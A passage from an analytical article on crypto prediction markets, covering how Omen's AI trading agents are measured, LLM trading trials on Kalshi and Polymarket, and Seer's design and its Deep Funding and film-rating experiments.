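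Several people in the forum liked the idea but not the terms. The team promised to increase Omen's transactions by at least 500%, which one commenter said would not be hard if Omen had only ten a day. The same commenter called the project a "$500k MVP", meaning a very expensive first version, and asked why GnosisDAO wouldn't own it. The team wanted to keep the rights to the interface at least until it released version one. In another reply, someone objected to paying for work the team had finished before asking for money. A Gnosis AI developer was more positive, and said agents would upload their probabilities and reasoning to a new contract so that Presagio could display them.

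It is unclear whether GnosisDAO ever voted on the grant or paid it. StableLab, a firm that votes on behalf of GNO holders, recorded its votes on GIP-112 and GIP-114 but none on GIP-113. That suggests there was no vote, but the log also omits GIP-118, so it may be incomplete. Gnosis' *The Rise of AI Agents in Prediction Markets* (2025) describes Presagio as "backed by" GIP-113 without mentioning a vote result. By July 2025, Presagio was live and Gnosis was inviting developers to open their own markets on it.

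### What the accuracy figures leave out

Gnosis reported that its best agents were about 65% accurate, and Olas (2024) claimed 79% in November 2024. Both companies were describing their own agents, and neither figure shows that the agents' forecasts added information that market prices didn't already reflect.

If 79% of Omen's questions end in "no", a program that always answers "no" is 79% accurate without doing any research. An accurate agent can also lose money. If it pays 0.85 for each token and wins 79% of the time, it loses about 7% of what it spends. An agent that pays 0.30 and wins 40% of the time makes a profit of a third of what it spends.

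Accuracy also doesn't measure how confident each forecast was. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) proposes judging agents by the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. Lower scores are better. If two agents are both right 79% of the time, one that always claims to be 79% sure scores 0.166 on average, while one that always claims to be 99% sure scores 0.206. Someone deciding how much to stake on a forecast would be much better off with the first agent.

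Nechepurenko and Shuvalov test whether an agent adds information by subtracting its Brier score from that of the market price. The difference is the agent's edge, which is zero if the agent copies the market price. Suppose the market price implies a 60% chance of an event and the agent forecasts 80%. If the event happens, the market price scores 0.16 and the agent 0.04, so the edge is 0.12. If it doesn't happen, the edge is −0.28. If the true chance is 80%, the edge averages 0.04.

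One concern is that AI models may copy the crowd's forecasts. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite results from ForecastBench, an earlier test, in which leading models of the time scored 0.122 on market questions when they could see the crowd's forecast and 0.136 when they couldn't (lower is better). Those models are now old, but the comparison shows how a model can look better by copying the crowd. If most of Omen's traders are AI agents, they have fewer human forecasts to copy.

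Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that detecting an average edge of 0.02 takes about 350 resolved forecasts, and that detecting an edge of 0.01 takes about four times as many. Omen's agents trade often enough to reach those numbers. If they recorded their probabilities in Gnosis AI's contract as planned, anyone could test whether they have an edge.

### What the activity figures count

Olas reported more than 300 active agents a day in November 2024, and Gnosis reported 361 in July 2025 and 8.2 million transactions in total. The total had passed 13 million by 29 January 2026, according to Olas' *Prediction Trader is Now Omenstrat* (2026). If the two totals count the same things, the agents made about 760,000 transactions a month between July 2025 and January 2026, up from about 340,000 a month in late 2024.

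About 10 million of the 13 million transactions were between agents, such as a trader paying a broker for an estimate, so the total rises when traders buy more forecasts, whether or not the forecasts are good. The companies' descriptions can also be imprecise. Olas wrote in November 2024 that the agents made "35%+" of transactions from Safe wallets on Gnosis Chain, while Köppelmann, quoted in the same post, said they made the majority.

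Olas gives operators another reason to keep their agents trading, since they can earn staking rewards in its own token on top of whatever the agents win or lose. An agent that loses 0.05 xDAI on an average bet but earns rewards worth 0.10 still makes money for its owner. These rewards could help small markets by covering research costs that a 0.20 xDAI profit can't. But a reward for activity would also pay for careless bets, whereas a pool pays agents, on average, only for moving the price closer to the truth. The "total ROI" on Olas's website combines staking rewards with prediction profits, so a good figure doesn't show that the forecasts made money.

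### From Omen to Polymarket

In January 2026 Olas renamed its Omen trader Omenstrat, partly to make room for agents on other markets. It now also offers Polystrat, which trades on Polymarket. The Defiant's *Two Prediction Markets Shut Down Hours Apart* reported in August 2026 that Polymarket and Kalshi, a US exchange, together had 93% of prediction market volume. It is unclear how much trading still happens on Omen. Polymarket should be a harder test for Olas's agents, because there they have to make money from other traders rather than from a pool that Gnosis funded.

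Other language models have struggled on these larger markets. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. The models could search the web, keep notes and trade every 15 to 45 minutes. Each lost between 16.0% and 30.8%. They also traded on Polymarket from 9 February and lost only 1.1% on average, but that trial was half as long and let them search all of Polymarket for trades. On Kalshi, they had to choose from 29 series of markets the researchers had picked.

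One model won 71.4% of its settled Polymarket bets, a rate between the accuracy figures from Gnosis and Olas, but the models as a group lost money. Zhang and colleagues also found no link between how much research a model did and how well it performed. That counts against the small-market argument, which depends on cheaper research producing better prices. AI companies have since released newer models, so the losses are a poor guide to what agents can do at the end of 2026. The losses also combine the effects of bad forecasts and bad trading.

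*Beyond Forecasting* (2026) describes Raven-Agent, which traded on a live Polymarket account and uses a language model only to estimate probabilities. Fixed rules that the model can't override choose the bets, decide their size and limit the risk. A fair comparison with the Prediction Arena models would require running both on the same decisions at the same prices. The paper also explains that developers can't easily train an agent to trade by trial and error, because every experiment costs real money and takes days to produce a result. Omen's small pools could make those experiments cheaper, since an agent can move the price there with a bet of only a few xDAI.

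## Seer, a later market on the same contracts

Seer is a second prediction market on Gnosis's contracts, created by people connected to Kleros, the court that settles Omen's disputes. Clément Lesaege, a co-founder and the chief technology officer of Kleros, presented the design in a July 2024 conference talk, *Seer, a next generation prediction market*. Seer opened that autumn with markets on the US election, and DefiLlama's records begin on 17 October 2024.

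Seer and Kleros have stayed close. *Prediction Markets Community Hub*, a 2026 plan for a meeting place at the Ethereum conference Devcon, lists Lesaege as Seer's representative and someone else as Kleros's. Kleros makes the final ruling in Seer's disputes and told users that trading on Seer would help Kleros grow. Most published accounts of Seer come from Seer or Kleros.

Seer is a separate project from Omen, with its own site and its own contracts on top of Gnosis's. Both use the Conditional Token Framework, Reality.eth and Kleros, and most of Seer's activity is on Gnosis Chain. Kleros' launch announcement, *Seer*, lists Omen as a different project, which was by then "the battlefield for GnosisAI agents".

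### What Seer changed

Gnosis's framework records outcome tokens in the ERC-1155 format, in which one contract tracks many kinds of token. Most exchanges on Ethereum are built for ERC-20, the format of ordinary coins. According to MEXC's *Building Trust in Prediction Markets* (2026), Seer wraps each outcome token as an ERC-20 token. Anyone can then open a pool for it on an existing exchange such as Swapr or Uniswap. Seer therefore doesn't need its own market maker, although someone still has to put money in the pool.

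Seer reduced the cost of holding long-term positions by changing the collateral. On Gnosis Chain, users bet with sDAI, which earns interest while the contract holds it. Seer's *Capital Efficency* explains the reasoning. Suppose a trader could earn 5% a year elsewhere and a token that settles in a year costs $0.10. The trader should buy only if the chance of winning is above 10.5%, to make up for the lost interest. In a four-year market the threshold would be about 12.2%, so long-term prices can stay wrong because no one has a reason to correct them. If the token instead costs 0.10 sDAI and pays 1 sDAI, the payout grows with interest and the threshold returns to 10%.

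The same applies to people who fund pools. Someone who expects to lose 2% to better-informed traders and gives up 5% in interest needs a 7% return from fees and rewards. With sDAI, 2% is enough. But sDAI doesn't prevent the 2% loss, or the larger loss when an answer comes out suddenly, as it did in DXdao's Ethereum 2.0 markets. In his talk, Lesaege called this "revelation loss" and suggested combining pools with auctions.

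Seer also paid people to take part. *Introducing Seer*, the launch thread, offered token rewards on top of trading fees to people who funded pools on Swapr and another exchange, Bunni, with a bonus for members of Proof of Humanity, a register of verified people. Kleros' *Seer: Airdrop to Kleros Jurors and Proof of Humanity Users* offered each of the first 1,000 eligible people outcome tokens worth 10 sDAI, or at most 10,000 sDAI in total. The tokens came in complete sets, such as five Trump tokens and five Harris tokens, so they were not a bet on any outcome. To qualify for later giveaways, claimants had to sell the tokens they thought overpriced in each of eight markets.

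Seer also changes what happens when a question can't be answered as written. On Omen, an "invalid" ruling pays every outcome equally. Seer's *Glossary* describes a separate token that redeems for the collateral if the market is invalid. Someone who bought only YES tokens then loses the whole stake, while someone who split sDAI into a full set can keep the invalid token as insurance. The token's price also gives an estimate of how likely the question is to be ruled invalid.

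### Numbers and conditions

Many of Seer's experiments use scalar markets, in which people bet on a number. If the bounds are 0 and 100 and the result is 70, an UP token pays (70 − 0)/(100 − 0), or 0.70, and a DOWN token pays 0.30. Someone who bought UP at 0.55 makes 0.15, while someone who bought it at 0.80 loses 0.10, even though 70 is well above the middle of the range. An UP price of 0.55 is a forecast of 55, not a 55% probability. Gnosis's contracts already allowed scalar markets and conditional claims on Omen, but Seer put both at the centre of its product.

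Seer also runs multi-scalar markets, which forecast how a total will be divided among candidates. Each candidate has a token that pays its final share, so if a project ends up with 3%, each of its tokens pays 0.03. A full set, with one token for each candidate, always pays 1.

Traders bet in a conditional market with outcome tokens from another market. Seer's *Conditional Markets* gives the example of a market on whether Nicolás Maduro would accept losing an election. Traders bet in it with "No" tokens from the market on whether he would win. If he wins, a trader who got those tokens by splitting sDAI breaks even, as in GnosisDAO's pilot. Seer also hosts token-price futarchy markets like the pilot's, but only on Gnosis Chain, according to its *Futarchy Markets*.

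In *Futarchy & Decision markets for deciding next Devcon*, Seer's side proposed using conditional markets to help choose a host city for the 2026 conference. For each city, one market would forecast attendance and another the average satisfaction score on a scale of 1 to 5. In the example, the forecasts were 7,119 attendees and a score of 4.33 for Buenos Aires, and 5,652 attendees and a score of 4.22 for Durban. The difference in satisfaction would change the value of an UP token by less than three cents. A supporter suggested narrowing the range to 3 to 5 if past scores always fell there, which would double both the difference in token value and the reward for a correct forecast.

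A Devcon organizer objected that markets about the location would weaken the team's position in negotiations with venues and hotels. The organizer also thought such markets would have counted against Bogotá, an earlier host city they considered the right choice. The supporter replied that the team could ignore the forecasts, and that people were already betting on the location. The organizer preferred markets on attendance, and the discussion moved to how to count the audience at each talk without publishing video of it. It is unclear whether any of these markets opened.

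### Distilled human judgment

Devcon's attendance is easy to measure once the event is over. Many other things people want to know, such as the worth of a piece of software, can't be measured directly, and people can game a proxy. In the essay that introduced info finance, Buterin suggested a way around this, which he called distilled human judgment. Kleros' *16 Movies, 1 Judge, and a Prediction Market* describes running markets on what a trusted but slow or expensive judge would say about every case. The judge then rules on only a few cases, and those rulings settle the bets. Traders don't know which cases will come up, so they have reason to price all of them carefully, and the prices stand in for the judge's rulings on the rest.

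Most of the markets never settle, so most of a trader's work would earn nothing. *Deep Funding*, by Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta, deals with this by letting traders use the same money in every market. Suppose a jury will score 10 of 100 projects, chosen at random. One unit of money splits into 100 tickets, one for each project. The tickets for the 10 scored projects will pay 0.10 each and the other 90 nothing, so the full set is still worth 1. Each ticket splits again into UP and DOWN tokens for that project's score. A trader who can make 10% in the average market then expects to make 10% on the whole unit. If the trader instead divided the unit among 100 separate markets, 90 of which returned the money, the same skill would earn 1%.

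Yeung and colleagues also expect prices to be less noisy than the jury. If traders don't know who the jurors will be, they can't bet on one juror's quirks, so the price should settle near the average verdict, which removes random error. A bias that all jurors share would remain in the price if traders knew about it, so the proposal suggests keeping jurors' identities secret during trading. Secrecy helps less when model builders can study previous verdicts. Deep Funding has published 628 of its jury's comparisons, and a model that fits them well will also learn the jurors' biases.

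### Deep Funding

Deep Funding applies this method to the open-source projects that Ethereum relies on. According to *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, an update from the organizers, a trial in late 2025 covered 45 code repositories. Expert jurors made about 700 comparisons, each time judging which of two repositories was more valuable to Ethereum and by what multiple. A data science contest drew 30 entries, and the winning model divided the trial's money. A prediction market on Seer ran at the same time and drew more than $10,000 in bets.

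Ten model builders received subsidies to trade there. Five made a profit and three a small loss. The operators put about $44,000 into the pools and got back about $38,000, so other traders gained roughly the $6,000 that the pools lost. That suggests the trading, on balance, moved prices towards the jury's verdicts. The operators call the $6,000 the cost of the information, about $133 per repository, but they have to assume that the final prices were closer to the jury's scores than the starting prices were.

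The main round was the first to let market prices allocate money. Gitcoin, a funding platform for open-source work, approved $350,000 for 98 repositories and the software they depend on. Three sets of markets divide it:

1. A multi-scalar market sets each repository's share. A share of 10% is worth $35,000.
2. A scalar market sets its "originality", the part of the credit that belongs to its own work. At 80%, the repository keeps $28,000.
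3. Another multi-scalar market divides the remaining $7,000 among its dependencies.

At the time of the update, model builders had placed only $1,500 in trades, so the prices mostly reflected their starting values, which came from the trial's winning model. The same model had picked 80 of 201 new candidates for the round. The operators then removed some by hand and added Deep Funding's own repository.

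The operators argue that a project gains nothing by inflating its own price, because other traders will profit at its expense. This works only if there are enough other traders. Suppose a project that deserves 1% of the funding buys its own token until the price implies 2%. It stands to receive an extra $3,500. If it paid 1.5 cents on average for tokens that later redeem for 1 cent, it would lose half a cent on each, so it would have to buy 700,000 tokens, for $10,500, to cancel the gain. That is seven times the total trading the operators had reported. Gitcoin's rules for the round let evaluators overrule the market if they suspect manipulation, which is probably the stronger safeguard in a market this small.

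Bots played a smaller part than the design intended. Yeung and colleagues expected most traders to be AIs, but people ran models on their own computers and uploaded a spreadsheet of weights, so nobody could reuse the models in later rounds. One contestant in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* combined eight public signals and tuned them on 162 known jury comparisons. This cut the error by about 12%, though that was measured on the same comparisons. The organizers set aside $25,000, far more than the traders had bet, to fund a new contest for model builders. Seer offered trading credits whose recipients could keep any profit and, after a loss, return only what was left.

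The jury was a bigger problem. Allan Niemerg, who built its new voting app, analysed the trial in *Lessons from Building Verdict*. Jurors disagreed about which of two projects was more valuable 40% of the time, compared with 50% if they had answered at random. The median juror called one project five times as valuable as the other, but the scores that best fitted all the comparisons implied only 1.8 times. One juror rated Solidity, Ethereum's main programming language, 999 times as valuable as a coding tool called Remix. That answer gave Solidity about 25% of the money, which would be $87,500 in the main round.

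Niemerg's app showed jurors a summary of each project and an AI's suggested answer. Jurors liked the summaries, but only about 20 people finished the process, even after Buterin shared the announcement. The suggestions make the verdicts less independent. Niemerg based the suggestions on a ranking by David Gasquez, who had competed in the earlier contest and traded in the market, and instructed the AI to depart from that ranking less than 10% of the time. To the extent that jurors follow the suggestions, a trader can profit by predicting what the AI will suggest.

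Gasquez, in *Deep Funding*, criticizes the project from a participant's point of view. The formula that combines the jury's comparisons has a very large effect on the results, and in the trial one repository, which holds proposals for changing Ethereum, got 30%. Gasquez also thinks that trading early matters more than having a good model, which may drive good modellers away. The hardest question in the critique is why the organizers don't pay projects directly from the comparisons. The best answer is that the operators had only about 200 comparisons for the 98 main repositories, or roughly four for each. A good market could add information to that, but one with $1,500 in trades probably doesn't add much.

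The operators planned to settle the markets after Gitcoin's next funding round. As of early December 2026, they do not appear to have published final allocations or a comparison of the prices with the jury's scores.

### Sixteen films and one judge

Kleros has finished a smaller test on Kleros Foresight, an interface it built on Seer. Kleros' *What the First Foresight Experiment Taught Us About Predicting Clément's Movie Taste* reports that 113 people traded from 5 March to 3 April 2026 on how Lesaege would rate 16 films. Scores were percentiles, so 65 would mean he liked a film more than 65% of those already on his list at Criticker, a film-rating site. Kleros gave $25 in credit to attendees of an Ethereum conference and to verified humans, and $50 to a few people Lesaege had picked.

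Lesaege then watched five films: the three with the highest market estimates, one chosen by a random number from the blockchain, and one of his own choice. Kleros compared the market's estimates with predictions from Criticker and from ChatGPT with and without Lesaege's rating history.

| Film | Market | ChatGPT with history | ChatGPT without | Criticker | Lesaege's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
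| *Demolition Man* (his choice) | 61 | 61 | 69 | 46 | 76 |
| *Judge Dredd* (random) | 54 | 57 | 45 | 24 | 37 |
| *Bacurau* | 67 | 55 | 83 | 62 | 30 |
| *12 Angry Men* | 71 | 30 | 90 | 79 | 27 |
| *Alien* | 70 | 55 | 88 | 86 | 23 |
| Average error | 32 | 19 | 39 | 38 | – |

Kleros reports an error of about 42 for ChatGPT without the history, across three runs, but the figures shown for the individual films average 39. It calls the market's win over Criticker "a real signal, not noise", but five films are too few to support that. The market was closer on three films and Criticker on two, and they ranked the films equally badly. Guessing 50 for every film would have given an average error of about 22, compared with the market's 32. The market's top three films were the three Lesaege liked least, so it was no help in choosing what to watch.

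Lesaege offered two explanations for the high estimates. He tends to remember and rate films he liked, so a decent film can rank low on his list. He also tends to watch films he expects to enjoy. Choosing the three highest of 16 rough estimates probably contributed too, because the highest estimates are more likely to be too high. A fully random choice of films would have tested the prices more fairly, but produced a less useful list of films to watch.

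A better-informed trader could have made a lot of money from these errors. A DOWN token on *Alien* cost about 0.30 at the close and paid 0.77. Lesaege was best placed to make that bet, since his own rating determined the payout. Reality.eth and Kleros can check whether someone reported a rating correctly, but not whether the judge gave it honestly. The best forecasts came from Lesaege's own ChatGPT, which had more information about his taste than the traders did. Lesaege chose the candidate films for the second round. Kleros also plans to try property valuation, where traders would price many buildings and appraisers would visit only some.

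### Seer in late 2026

Seer remains small. DefiLlama counted about $304,000 in its contracts on 20 November 2026, down from a peak of $2.01 million in October 2025. Most of the fall came after April 2026, when the total was still $1.4 million. About 90% of the remaining money was on Gnosis Chain. Trading has held up better, with about $194,000 traded in the latest 30 days against an average of roughly $250,000 a month since launch. These figures cover only Gnosis Chain and Ethereum, so they leave out Deep Funding's trades, which took place on the Optimism network. Seer ranked 16th among the prediction markets that DefiLlama tracks and held 0.1% of their money.
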